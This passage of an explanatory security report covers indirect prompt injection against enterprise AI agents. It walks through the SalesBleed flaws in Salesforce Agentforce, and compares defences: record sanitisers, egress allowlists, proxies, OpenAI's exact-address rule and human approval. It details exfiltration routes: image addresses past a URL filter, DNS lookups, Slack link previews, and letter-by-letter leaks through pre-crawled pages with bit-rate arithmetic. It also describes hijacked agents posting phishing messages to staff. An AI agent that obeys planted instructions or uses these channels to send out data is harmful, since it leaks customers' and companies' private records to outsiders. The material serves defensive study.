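Researchers continued to find attacks that started from public forms. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), the company Capsule Security found that attackers could use such forms to extract corporate data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches. The summary dates from April 2026, seven months after Salesforce started enforcing Trusted URLs.

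On 24 September 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, a set of three flaws in Agentforce. According to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the attack started the same way as ForcedLeak, with the attacker submitting a lead containing hidden instructions through a web-to-lead form. Agentforce followed the instructions when it later processed the lead during normal work.

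Poireault writes that the attack needed no interaction from the victim, which is true in that nobody had to click a link or approve anything unusual. In the version Antipov (2026) describes in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, however, an employee still had to ask Agentforce to process the new lead. This condition is easily met, because sales teams collect leads in order to follow them up.

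Agentforce assigns tasks to subagents. According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), the subagent in Zenity's test could query the accounts table, which holds company data, as well as the leads table. Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses, and pointed out that an attacker could have requested anything else the subagent's search tool could reach. Antipov adds that the agent could reach only records the employee had permission to see. An injection could therefore do more harm if a sales director's agent reads it than if a trainee's agent does.

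### Past the URL filter

As in ForcedLeak, the agent put the data into the address of an image. Trusted URLs should now have blocked that address, but the filter mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so an attacker who knew about these errors could write an untrusted address that the filter let through.

Poireault reports that the data left through DNS, the system that computers use to find the numerical address of a domain. If stolen data forms part of a domain name, looking up the name passes the data to whoever runs that domain's name server, even if the browser never receives an image or connects to the attacker's website. A full domain name can have at most 253 characters, so a single lookup carries only a few company names and deal sizes, but more data can leak if employees keep asking about the same lead.

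Agentforce sometimes showed the employee a notice that security policy had blocked the content when, Antipov reports, the request had already gone out with the data. An employee would reasonably conclude that the protection had worked. To find out whether such a filter works, a company has to check its network traffic rather than rely on the on-screen warning. Antipov compares the Agentforce flaw to one that researchers found the same month in Kiro, a coding tool, which could send data to an attacker before the user pressed the button to allow it.

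### Slack as an exit and as a target

Zenity's second way of getting data out used Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service. When a link appears in a message, Slack fetches the linked page to show a preview. If the agent posts a link to the attacker's server with customer data in the address, Slack's fetch delivers that data to the attacker without anyone clicking.

Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, had described this risk two years earlier, drawing on work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger had also noted a remedy: an app can turn off link previews for the messages it posts. A company that wants to control how data leaves its systems can easily overlook previews because Slack makes the request from its own servers. A policy that restricts where an employee's browser may load images from does not affect that request.

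三村 explains that both leaks relied on getting past Trusted URLs. The third flaw instead involved an action for replying to a thread, which was part of Agentforce's standard set of Slack tools. The agent could use it without asking the employee and without clearly showing who had initiated the message. An outsider could therefore submit a lead that made the company's own agent post a phishing message in an internal discussion, to trick readers into giving away passwords or other information.

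Colleagues have good reason to trust a message from the company's agent more than an email from a stranger. A URL filter could stop such a message if it linked to an untrusted website, but not if it contained no link, for example if it asked people to reply with confidential information.

The lead remained in the Leads table throughout. Antipov points out that each new query about it gave the planted instruction another chance to work.

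### When Salesforce fixed SalesBleed

Zenity reported the flaws to Salesforce on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that Salesforce fully fixed the URL bypass on 18 August, while Antipov and 三村 write that the researchers confirmed the fix on 19 August. Salesforce most likely finished the repair on the 18th and Zenity verified it the next day, though none of the three writers says so explicitly.

Poireault also treats this repair as having resolved the issues, which seems right for the two leaks, but the phishing flaw took longer to fix. By 20 August, Slack messages from the agent correctly showed who had initiated them. On 21 September, Zenity confirmed the last change, which makes the agent ask the user by default before taking risky actions in Slack. Salesforce therefore took 11 weeks from the report to close the leaks and up to 16 weeks to fix everything.

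The last change requires an employee to approve the agent's message before it is sent. Like the confirmations in Claude Desktop, this works only if employees read what they approve. An employee may well notice a strange message to colleagues more easily than one unexpected file request among many, since a chat message is short and written for people to read.

三村 found no CVE number (the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability) for SalesBleed and no public sign that anyone had used it in a real attack. This is only partly reassuring, because a company whose agent had leaked a few deal sizes through a DNS lookup might never have found out, especially if the employee had seen a message saying that the content was blocked.

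### What the fixes left in place

In 2025 Salesforce restricted the URLs to which an agent's output could send data, and in 2026 it repaired that restriction. None of the reported fixes stopped outsiders from submitting leads or writing instructions in them. 三村 therefore describes Trusted URLs as one layer in a wider defence, not a way to prevent prompt injection itself.

Checking what agents sent out let Salesforce protect all its customers, including those who already had a malicious lead and didn't know it, without searching any of their databases. But the protection was fragile. Less than nine months after Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs, Zenity reported a way round it, and an attacker who found the same errors would have needed only one new lead to exploit them.

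| | GitHub issue | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2025 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| Entry | An issue on a public repository | The description field of a web-to-lead form | A web-to-lead form |
| Trigger | The owner asks the agent to look at open issues | An employee asks the agent to answer a lead's questions | An employee asks the agent to process a new lead |
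| Data reached | Private repositories, including the owner's salary | Leads' email addresses | Company names, deal sizes and email addresses |
| Exit | A public pull request | An image address on an expired but still permitted domain | An image address that got past the URL filter, or a Slack link preview |
| Fix | No server patch, according to Invariant Labs, which advised restricting the agent | Salesforce secured the domain and enforced Trusted URLs | Salesforce repaired the filter, labelled the agent's Slack messages and required confirmation for risky Slack actions |

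## The case for sanitising records

If somebody deletes the stranger's line from the double-charge ticket before an agent reads the ticket, the line can't cause the agent to send customer details to an outside address, approve a refund, alter an account, post a phishing message to staff or copy the line into another agent's memory. A check on what agents send out has to recognise each of these harms separately, and some of them, such as a changed refund status, never leave the company's systems.

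Sanitising also protects agents that the company hasn't built yet. If the support desk adds a second assistant next year, that assistant will read the same sanitised tickets, even if it can send data out through new channels.

Most of Noma's advice after ForcedLeak was about records. Salesforce Ben lists auditing leads, sanitising untrusted data, and validating input and detecting injections in every field that users control.

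Removing the injection helps even when another check would have prevented the damage, because a hijacked agent wastes turns proposing actions that the system then blocks instead of doing the job it was given. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines a sanitiser with a check on where an agent's actions go. In tests with a small model, Qwen3-8B, that check alone stopped every attempt to redirect an action to the attacker. Adding the sanitiser raised the share of travel tasks that the agent completed under attack from 24.3% to 34.3%, with a similar gain on Slack tasks.

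### Ways to clean a record

The simplest method removes text that people can't see. GitHub (2025) added such a filter to its MCP server, the one in the Pacman demonstration, and turned it on by default. It strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden parts of code blocks from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. Legitimate users lose almost nothing, since the filter removes only what readers wouldn't have seen. It targets the kind of hidden attack that Nakibly and Babo counted and doesn't remove instructions written in visible text.

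Pattern rules match wording or formatting that is typical of attacks. Lim and colleagues' rules remove forged chat turns, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. The rules don't use a language model, so an injection can't hijack them. But people have to write each rule, and one of these rules matches the benchmark's attack template. The gains on travel and Slack tasks may therefore be smaller against a real attacker.

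Trained classifiers learn from examples instead, and most of them label a whole email or web page as safe or unsafe. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge each token separately and delete only those that are part of an instruction to an AI. If an email asks John to pay by Friday and also tells John's email assistant to forward his bank statements, the filter should delete only the second request. They trained the basic version on 4,000 ordinary texts in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions to AI systems. It needed no examples of real attacks. The researchers chose a model that can't follow instructions, because a filter that can is itself open to injection.

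A language model can also rewrite the record. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, took about 19,000 harmless texts, inserted unrelated instructions at various positions and trained a model to return each text without them. They also included unaltered texts so that the model learned to leave harmless content alone. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, skipped the training and prompted a general-purpose model to remove anything suspicious from each tool's output.

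Both of these rewriting filters receive the user's request along with the text. Wang and colleagues explain why using the example of an email titled "TODOs for the week", which consists of instructions. A filter that deleted every instruction would leave nothing for a user who had asked about the week's tasks.

The most drastic method is to extract a few facts from the record and discard the text.

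### At entry, in the store or at the moment of reading

A company can run any of these filters when a record arrives, across the whole store, or each time an agent reads a record.

A filter at entry processes each record once, before indexing, so an instruction it catches never gets into the search index, a cache or an agent's notes. The company can also hold a suspicious ticket for a person to check. But the filter has to pick out what matters in a ticket before anyone has asked a question about it. It also misses older tickets and entries that an attacker writes directly into the vector database, as Snyk did.

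A sweep of stored records, such as the audit Noma recommended, can find an old injection before an agent reads it. The company has to repeat the sweep whenever it gets a better detector, and even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms across millions of records. If a filter rewrites records in place, it may also damage the only copy of what a customer wrote.

A filter applied at read time processes only the passages that an agent retrieves, and it can take the user's request into account. It leaves the stored record unchanged, so a filtering mistake affects one answer without damaging the record. However, the injection also stays in the record, and any agent connected without the filter will read it in full. The filter also has to run on every read. Checking against a list of patterns adds negligible computation, but a filter that rewrites text adds a model call to every tool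 result.

GitHub's filter and all the sanitisers in the tests below work when an agent reads a record. The results are therefore evidence about protecting an agent that uses such a filter, but much weaker evidence that a company could clean ten years of stored tickets.

### Results on benchmarks

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office systems, and plants injections in the tools' output. Researchers measure how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how often it completes the user's task. All three filters below protected GPT-4o against the same type of attack, which presents the injection as an important message to handle first.

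| Filter | Attack success without → with filter | Tasks completed when not under attack, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues: token classifier, version also trained on injections | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% |
| Wang and colleagues: trained rewriter | 42.2% → 0.2% | About one percentage point lower, averaged over AgentDojo and a second benchmark |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues: prompted rewriter | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% |

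The success rate without a filter varies from 35% to 58%, so the filters can't be ranked by their final scores. The changes in completed tasks are also uncertain. The rise reported by Das and colleagues is eight tasks and is probably due to chance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that scores varied by more than five points either way between runs, and that nine tasks repeatedly went worse with the filter. In seven of these, the agent made a mistake although the filter had kept the necessary information, and in the other two the filter had removed something the agent needed.

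The result most relevant to a support desk comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations to which Bhagwatkar and colleagues added attempts to steal data. Their filter cut the attack success rate from 56.1% to zero without lowering the number of tasks the agent completed. On Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, although they describe their security as perfect on all four benchmarks they used. They attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark, which counts the use of some harmless tools as a successful attack.

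Bhagwatkar and colleagues also consider the standard attacks weak, because many can be recognised by their formatting. When they let an attacker adapt to the filter, 30% of attacks on the Slack tasks succeeded.

Filtering helps less when the model already resists injections. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Das and colleagues' filter reduced the attack success rate from 5.0% to 0.7%. This reduction is still worthwhile for a record that agents may read a thousand times.

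Sanitisers performed much worse on real documents. For *PARSE*, Pai (2026) built 122 tasks from company filings, regulations, medical and scientific abstracts, and reports on software failures. A language model wrote an injection for each task in the professional style of the document, so there was no odd formatting to detect. Pai's sanitiser scores how directive a document is. For the more directive ones, it lists the facts, rewrites the suspicious sentences and checks that every fact is still there. It gives the rest a simple paraphrase.

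Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 31 of the injections without a defence and 19 with Pai's sanitiser, but this reduction wasn't statistically significant after Pai corrected for having tested seven defences. The share of tasks completed fell from 91.8% to 86.9% with the sanitiser. Paraphrasing every document stopped only one injection, although it had reduced attack success by 55% to 84% in Pai's earlier tests on synthetic documents.

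Two techniques that leave the document unchanged did almost as well as the sanitiser. One puts markers around the retrieved text, and the other repeats the original instructions after it. Each reduced successful injections to 23, with almost no change in completed tasks. With so few cases, the difference from the sanitiser's 19 may be chance. On this evidence, a company whose documents resemble Pai's would get most of the benefit without rewriting them. However, nobody checked the generated injections by hand, so some may have been unrealistic.

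### What each layer added in a RAG chatbot

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, tested three defences on a customer-support chatbot that searched 500 product documents:

- Input screening checks the user's message with pattern rules and a classifier.
- Context assembly labels each piece of text by source and tells the model to put the operator's instructions first. It also scans retrieved passages for typical injection phrases, and removes or flags those that match.
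- Output auditing checks the reply before the user sees it.

Every combination was tested against 284 attacks, 100 in documents and 184 in users' messages. The figures are averages over GPT-4o and two small open models.

| Active layers | Attack success | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context assembly | 51.8% | 1.3% |
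| Output auditing | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input screening and context assembly | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input screening and output auditing | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Context assembly and output auditing | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Of the three layers, only context assembly acts on records. On its own it reduced attack success by 19.6 percentage points, the least of the three. Adding it to the other two reduced attack success by a further 15.4 points, compared with 11.1 for input screening and 20.2 for output auditing. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test the passage scanner separately from the source labels, so it's unclear how much of these reductions came from sanitising. Eight of the 32 attacks that got past all three layers were worded as mild suggestions, which the scanner's list of phrases didn't cover.

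The layers together achieve less than the sum of their individual effects, although Ahmed and colleagues claim they achieve more. In their results, the separate reductions are 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points, which add up to 79.6, while the full system achieved a reduction of 60.1. The layers overlap, as expected when several of them can stop the same attack.

The false-positive rates are also odd, because the full system interfered with fewer harmless queries than input screening alone, even though extra layers can't unblock a query that screening has already blocked. Ahmed and colleagues measured these rates on harmless questions, so the rates don't show how many genuine tickets the scanner would damage.

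### Tickets are full of instructions

Support tickets consist largely of requests such as "please reset my account", so an imperative sentence in one is no evidence of an attack.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the user log in first. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defence, 10% with a detector called PIGuard, and none with a detector from the company ProtectAI.

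A third detector, PromptGuard2, did no damage when there was no attack. But whenever it detected an injection, it discarded the tool's entire output, including the information the agent needed. Under attack, the share of completed tasks fell from 55.5% to 20.8%, and 27.2% of attacks still succeeded.

These detectors classify each output as a whole. Li and colleagues didn't test filters that delete only the injected words, which should preserve more of the output. Lim and colleagues' system includes such a filter. Using a weaker model, it completed 44.8% of the same benchmark's tasks under attack, and none of its actions went to an attacker's target.

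Deleting less text makes the problem smaller, but someone still has to decide which instructions to delete. Suppose the double-charge ticket contains the six statements below. A strict filter deletes any sentence with a command, a recommendation or a word such as "please" or "should". The rule comes from *VIGIL* (2026), which applies it to descriptions of software tools, where commands rarely belong. A lenient filter, like the one from Das and colleagues, deletes only text addressed to an AI.

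| What the ticket contains | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the customer paid twice in March | Keeps | Keeps |
| A request to refund the second payment | Deletes | Keeps |
| A request not to close the account | Deletes | Keeps |
| An instruction to any AI reading the ticket to reveal other customers' details | Deletes | Deletes |
| A request that staff send the account history to an outside address | Deletes | Keeps |
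| A false statement that the company refunds double charges without review | Keeps | Keeps |

After the strict filter, the agent can see that the customer paid twice, but not that the customer wants a refund and needs the account to stay open. The filter would remove even more of a bug report, because the steps for reproducing a fault are a list of commands.

The lenient filter keeps the whole complaint, along with the request to send the account history elsewhere. That request may be genuine, for example if the customer wants an accountant to have a copy. No filter can tell from the wording alone whether the request is genuine or an attack by someone who doesn't own the account.

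Both filters keep the false statement about refunds because it contains no instruction. If an agent retrieves the ticket next month, it may repeat the statement to an employee as company policy.

### Extracting fixed fields

Defenders of sanitisation reasonably reply that an agent often doesn't need the customer's sentences. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a way to do without them. When an agent decides to call a tool, a language model specifies what data the agent expects, its format, and the limits on its values. The model then extracts only that data from the tool's result, so the rest never reaches the agent.

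The fields for the double-charge ticket might be a customer number, two invoice numbers, a problem type and a requested action, with the last two chosen from fixed lists. "Please refund the second payment" becomes the value "refund". No field can hold the instruction to reveal other customers' details or the false statement about company policy, so the filter no longer has to classify sentences as malicious or harmless.

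The protection depends on how narrow the fields are. An invoice number leaves no room for an instruction, but a free-text "summary" field would bring back much of the original problem. ForcedLeak, for example, relied on the lead form's long description field.

The extracting model still reads the injection, and an attacker may be able to make it fill in a wrong value. If the model has no tools, and an ordinary program rejects anything that doesn't fit the form, the attacker can't do much more than that. But a wrong value can still cause harm, and an attacker doesn't need an injection to ask for a refund that isn't due, so the company still has to check the request against its payment records.

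An agent may need only a few fields to handle a refund or password reset. But a customer with a fault that nobody has reported before has to describe it in free text, and the agent has to read that description to help.

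## The case for validating what the agent sends out

Supporters of output validation assume that an agent that has to read free text will eventually read an injection that no filter has removed, so they try to make a successful injection harmless. Even if the stranger's ticket about a double charge takes over the support agent completely, the customers' details don't reach the stranger, because ordinary software checks everything the agent sends out.

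Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, calls this approach containment in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026), a write-up of Bullen's March 2026 talk. Like the support desk, Stripe can't do without untrusted text or private data, so it takes external communication away from any agent that has both. Willison also considers external communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent far less useful.

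Bullen doesn't think better models will make validation unnecessary. The talk cited a public competition in which 1.5% to 6.7% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and Bullen said that even 0.1% would be too many. Those models are now old. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports July 2026 tests in which an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models without extra safeguards, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at 0.09%, a thousand independent reads of a malicious record would give about a 59% chance of at least one success.

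OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the problem to social engineering. In one 2025 attack, an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring told the reader's assistant that it had authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular request from the user. OpenAI says filters on incoming text usually miss attacks like this, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Employers don't expect customer-service staff to detect every lie, so they limit the refunds that one employee can give, and OpenAI recommends similar limits for agents.

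### The exits of a support agent

Before a company can guard the exits, it has to find them. An agent that handles support tickets or sales leads may have all of these:

| Exit | How the data leaves | What sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Image address | The agent's reply contains an image with the data in its address | The employee's browser, when it displays the reply |
| Link | The reply contains a link with the data in its address | The employee's browser, after a click |
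| Link preview | The agent posts such a link in a chat | The chat service, when it fetches the page for a preview |
| Web request | The agent opens a page with the data in its address | The server that runs the agent |
| DNS lookup | The data forms part of a domain name | Whichever computer looks up the name, even if it never connects to the site |
| Email | The agent writes the data in a message | The company's mail server |
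| Public post | The agent puts the data in a public issue, pull request or document | The service that hosts the post |
| Outside tool | The agent puts the data in a search query or an upload | The agent's connection to the tool's provider |

Data can leak through channels that look internal. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email users at their own address without asking for approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, so data leaked when the user opened a message. The agent in the note-taking product Notion had a search tool that accepted full web addresses as queries, and a researcher used it to send out a client list. PromptArmor, a security company, found that the personal agent OpenClaw leaks data through link previews by default when people use it over Telegram.

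The right-hand column determines where a check has to be. A filter on the agent's server can't stop a request from an employee's browser, so the company also needs to check each reply before displaying it. Checking only replies would miss even more than filtering only on the server. In the experiments in *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), the agent's final answer looked harmless in 95% of successful attacks, because the data had already left in a web request.

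### Allowlists and proxies

A domain allowlist is the simplest check on destinations. Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained an injection, and put a secret in the agent's context. The agent ran on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b. They then compared several defences, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
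|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Markers around the web page's text | 100% | 100% |
| A warning in the agent's standing instructions | 67% | 67% |
| Markers and warning together | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the injection took over the agent every time, but the attacker got nothing. This is what containment aims for, and it didn't depend on the model's judgement. But the attacker's domain was clearly not on the list, so the list could hardly have failed to block it.

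An allowlist controls which servers the agent can contact, but not who can read the data sent there. A permitted site may redirect visitors elsewhere or let anyone open an account. Attackers can also take over a permitted domain, as Noma did for $5 in ForcedLeak. Anthropic's Claude Cowork blocked most outside domains but had to allow Anthropic's own, and researchers used that domain to upload a user's files to their own account.

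The list also needs a program to enforce it, one that the agent can't persuade to make exceptions. An egress proxy is a server that every outgoing connection has to go through, and it refuses connections that the rules don't allow. If the agent's machine can reach nothing except the proxy, the proxy can reject a domain name before any DNS lookup happens, which stops data from leaving that machine through DNS. An employee's browser still makes its own lookups, as in SalesBleed.

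Stripe uses an open-source proxy called Smokescreen. The company also has to know which of its services are agents. According to the write-up of Bullen's talk, it routes requests to language models through one known point and tags the services that make them, since every agent needs a language model. If a developer tries to give a tagged service internet access, an automated check blocks the change until it passes a stricter review. A new agent therefore starts without internet access, even if its developers have never heard of prompt injection.

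Tools run by other companies need finer rules than a list of permitted domains, because a permitted service can hold both Stripe's documents and an attacker's. Stripe's agents reach these tools through a central server called Toolshed, which can inspect each call. It could, for example, block agents from writing to a Google Doc outside Stripe's own account.

For web searches, Stripe uses an OpenAI service that returns stored results without contacting the websites. Bullen conceded that this sends the data to OpenAI instead. The service still helps against a stranger who planted a malicious ticket, because that person can't read OpenAI's logs.

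This design has a gap for agents that write their own code, because they can call a company's internal services without using any tool that Stripe has registered. In March 2026 Stripe was working on a proxy for all connections out of the isolated environments where these agents run. The write-up doesn't include figures on how many attacks Stripe's controls have stopped or how much legitimate work they have blocked.

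### OpenAI's rule for exact addresses

A company can list the few services its support agent needs, but ChatGPT's users expect it to open pages anywhere on the web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that a list of trusted sites doesn't suit that kind of browsing, because redirects can take a request from a trusted site to an attacker's, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

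OpenAI checks the full address instead. It runs a crawler that discovers public pages the way a search engine does, with no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or image on its own, the system checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If so, the agent can load it. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, security researcher Johann Rehberger adds that ChatGPT also seems to trust addresses users type themselves.

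Suppose an agent follows an injected instruction to add a customer's phone number to the end of a web address. A domain allowlist lets the request through if the domain is on the list, whatever comes after the domain name. OpenAI's rule blocks it even on a reputable site, because the crawler has never encountered the address with that phone number in it.

The rule works even if an attacker owns the site, because an address that existed before the conversation can't contain anything the agent learned during it. This remains true if the page redirects to other sites, so redirects lose most of their value to an attacker. They did work against an earlier version of ChatGPT's check, which always allowed bing.com. The security company Tenable got past it with Bing links that redirect to other sites.

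The rule is also more permissive than a typical allowlist, because the agent can open an obscure blog if the crawler has visited it. It works less well for private or newly created pages. Support customers send links to parcel-tracking pages, shared screenshots and their own documents, and a public crawler will have visited few of these. A company that copied the rule would have to add exceptions or ask an employee each time.

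OpenAI limits its claim to quiet leaks through the address itself. The page may still contain false information or another injection.

### What still leaks through known addresses

An attacker can publish several pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and plant an instruction that makes the agent choose among them according to the secret. The attacker can then see in the server log which page the agent opened, even though none of the addresses contains the secret. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI acknowledges this leak in its paper on the rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

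In 2023, Rehberger described how to leak data one character at a time, using a separate web address for each character. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reported that nine of 36 such addresses got past OpenAI's check at the time. Radware's *ZombieAgent* later showed that ready-made addresses also get around a ban on altering links. In July 2026, a researcher made Claude reveal a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow links that spelled them out one letter at a time. The attack worked until Anthropic stopped Claude's fetching tool from opening links it found on fetched pages.

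The size of the leak depends on how many addresses the agent can choose from. A choice among k addresses carries at most log2(k) bits, so 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, carry about 5.2 bits per request. A random 16-character code made from the same 36 symbols holds

16 × log2(36) ≈ 83 bits.

Dividing by the bits per request and rounding up gives the number of requests needed to steal the code:

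| Known addresses | Bits per request | Requests for the whole code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 83 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 5 |

The attacker has to double the number of pages to gain one more bit per request, so publishing more pages soon stops being worthwhile. A short secret takes far fewer requests to reveal than a long one. One request can reveal whether a customer plans to cancel, and 10,000 pages are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN in a single request. OpenAI's rule therefore protects an access key much better than it protects the small facts in a sales database.

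Rehberger suggests making the leak harder to exploit by having the agent keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or by stopping it from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either way, if a character occurs twice in the code, the attacker sees only the first request for it. Requests may also arrive out of order. An attacker could get round both problems by using a separate set of pages for each position in the code, but 16 positions would require 16 × 36 = 576 pages, all of which the crawler has to find first.

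A cap on the total number of requests limits the leak more directly. With 4,096 addresses and a cap of three automatic requests, the agent can leak at most 36 bits per session. The attacker would still have to guess the other 47 bits, which allow more than 100 trillion combinations. But a stored injection can work in many sessions, so the planted ticket might leak a different part of the code each time. To stop this, the company would have to count requests across sessions or find and remove the ticket.

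These figures are upper limits, because agents make mistakes. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, offered agents several links and tried to infer from the one they opened what they were looking for. With four links, the inference was right 93.8% of the time. With 16 clearly different links, it was right only 50% of the time, and with 16 overlapping ones 13%. If the errors are spread evenly over the other links, the information that gets through is

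log2(k) − h(e) − e × log2(k − 1),

where e is the error rate and h(e) = −e × log2(e) − (1 − e) × log2(1 − e). This gives about 1.6 bits for four links and 1.0 for 16 clearly different ones, so the longer list actually revealed less. An agent following an explicit code of one address per letter would probably make fewer errors, since it wouldn't have to judge which page was relevant.

Liang and colleagues then built an attack that works without instructing the agent to send anything. They took web pages that agents were likely to read and added a link for further references. The link led to the attacker's site, which offered a choice of topics and then narrower topics within the one the agent chose. After about six requests per question, the attacker could usually infer the topic of the user's question. The attack scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of inferred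 topics that were right with the share of real topics that were found. Four published defences lowered this score by no more than 0.03.

They didn't test OpenAI's rule. It should stop this version, because the attacker's site creates its pages during the visit and the crawler can't have fetched them beforehand. A fixed set of pages on broad subjects might still get through.

The paper's own defence downloads every link on a page and lets the agent pick from the local copies, so the attacker can't tell which one the agent read. This cut the attacker's F1 score to 0.39 but raised the number of pages fetched per question from 6.5 to 27.9.

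### Checking the contents

Checking where an agent sends data doesn't help much when the agent has a legitimate reason to post in public. In August 2025, GitHub added secret scanning to its hosted MCP server. The server scans everything an agent sends to tools that work on public repositories, and blocks the call by default if it finds a credential such as an access key. Users can override the block if they meant to publish the text.

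Secret scanning works because many access keys have a recognisable format, which salaries and customer complaints lack. GitHub says the feature won't stop leaks of data other than secrets, or leaks through channels it doesn't scan.

An agent can also send a secret in pieces. When Lan and colleagues had their agent split a secret into four parts, recognisable data appeared in the first request in 26% of runs, compared with 97% when it sent the secret whole. The exact size of this drop is doubtful, because they report only 16% for the first three requests together, and under their own definition that figure cannot be lower than the one for the first request alone. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, because the small model often failed to complete all the steps.

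### Controlling where data may flow

A data-flow rule doesn't need to recognise a secret. After the Pacman attack, for example, Invariant Labs recommended limiting agents to one repository per session. The company's program compares an agent's calls to GitHub tools within a session and raises a violation if two of them name different repositories or owners. The agent can read the issues on the public Pacman repository, but it can't open a private repository afterwards, whatever instructions the issues contain. The rule would have stopped the theft before the owner's salary reached the context window.

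The guarantee covers only the tools named in the rule, and only within one session. If the agent also has an email tool or long-term memory, the company needs further rules for those. A developer whose work spans two repositories would have to use separate sessions or turn the rule off.

A support desk could adapt the rule to one customer per session. An allowlist of email recipients would let the agent send other customers' details to the stranger, because the stranger is the proper recipient of a reply to their own ticket. Under the adapted rule, the agent could open only the stranger's account, but it could no longer search old tickets freely, because the results contain text from other customers.

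More general systems use information-flow control, which means they label each piece of data by its source or sensitivity and track the labels as the agent works. *APPA* (2026) tested such a system with three models, in 120 runs per model under standard conditions. The system reduced the number of successful attacks from between 14 and 17, depending on the model, to zero. It also reduced the number of runs in which the agent completed its task from between 100 and 110 to between 77 and 91. These figures probably overstate slightly how much the system hindered the agent, since one task asked the agent only to look up a customer but gave credit only if it also resolved the ticket.

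Such rules block more or less work depending partly on how a company divides tasks among its agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) modelled this without running a language model. Restrictive labels spread less when more agents share the work, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the amount of work blocked. The support desk might therefore have one agent search old tickets and another, which never sees them, send the emails.

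### Asking a person

Some messages have to go to outsiders, and no fixed rule can determine whether each one is appropriate. At Stripe, a person reviews any sensitive action by an agent, which Bullen roughly defines as changing a live system, communicating widely or sending a message. These reviews also cover some harm inside the company. Developers label each tool according to whether it changes live systems, how sensitive its data is and whether it broadcasts data internally, and the software uses these labels to determine when to request a review.

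Anthropic has measured how poorly people review agents' actions. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a company's employees would. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline over a session is worrying for a support desk where an employee approves a hundred replies a day. Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would still have let through 11%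 of the commands.

People pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI asks for approval only when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and shows the user that information. An employee is more likely to notice another customer's phone number than a suspicious web address.

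Stripe tries to reduce interruptions. According to the write-up, Bullen suggested queueing requests while the agent continues with other work, and carrying out reversible actions at once with an option to undo them. Bullen also suggested having a second language model review actions before they reach a person. That model could make mistakes too, so it offers weaker protection than a fixed rule.

### Closing more exits, and the ones that stay open

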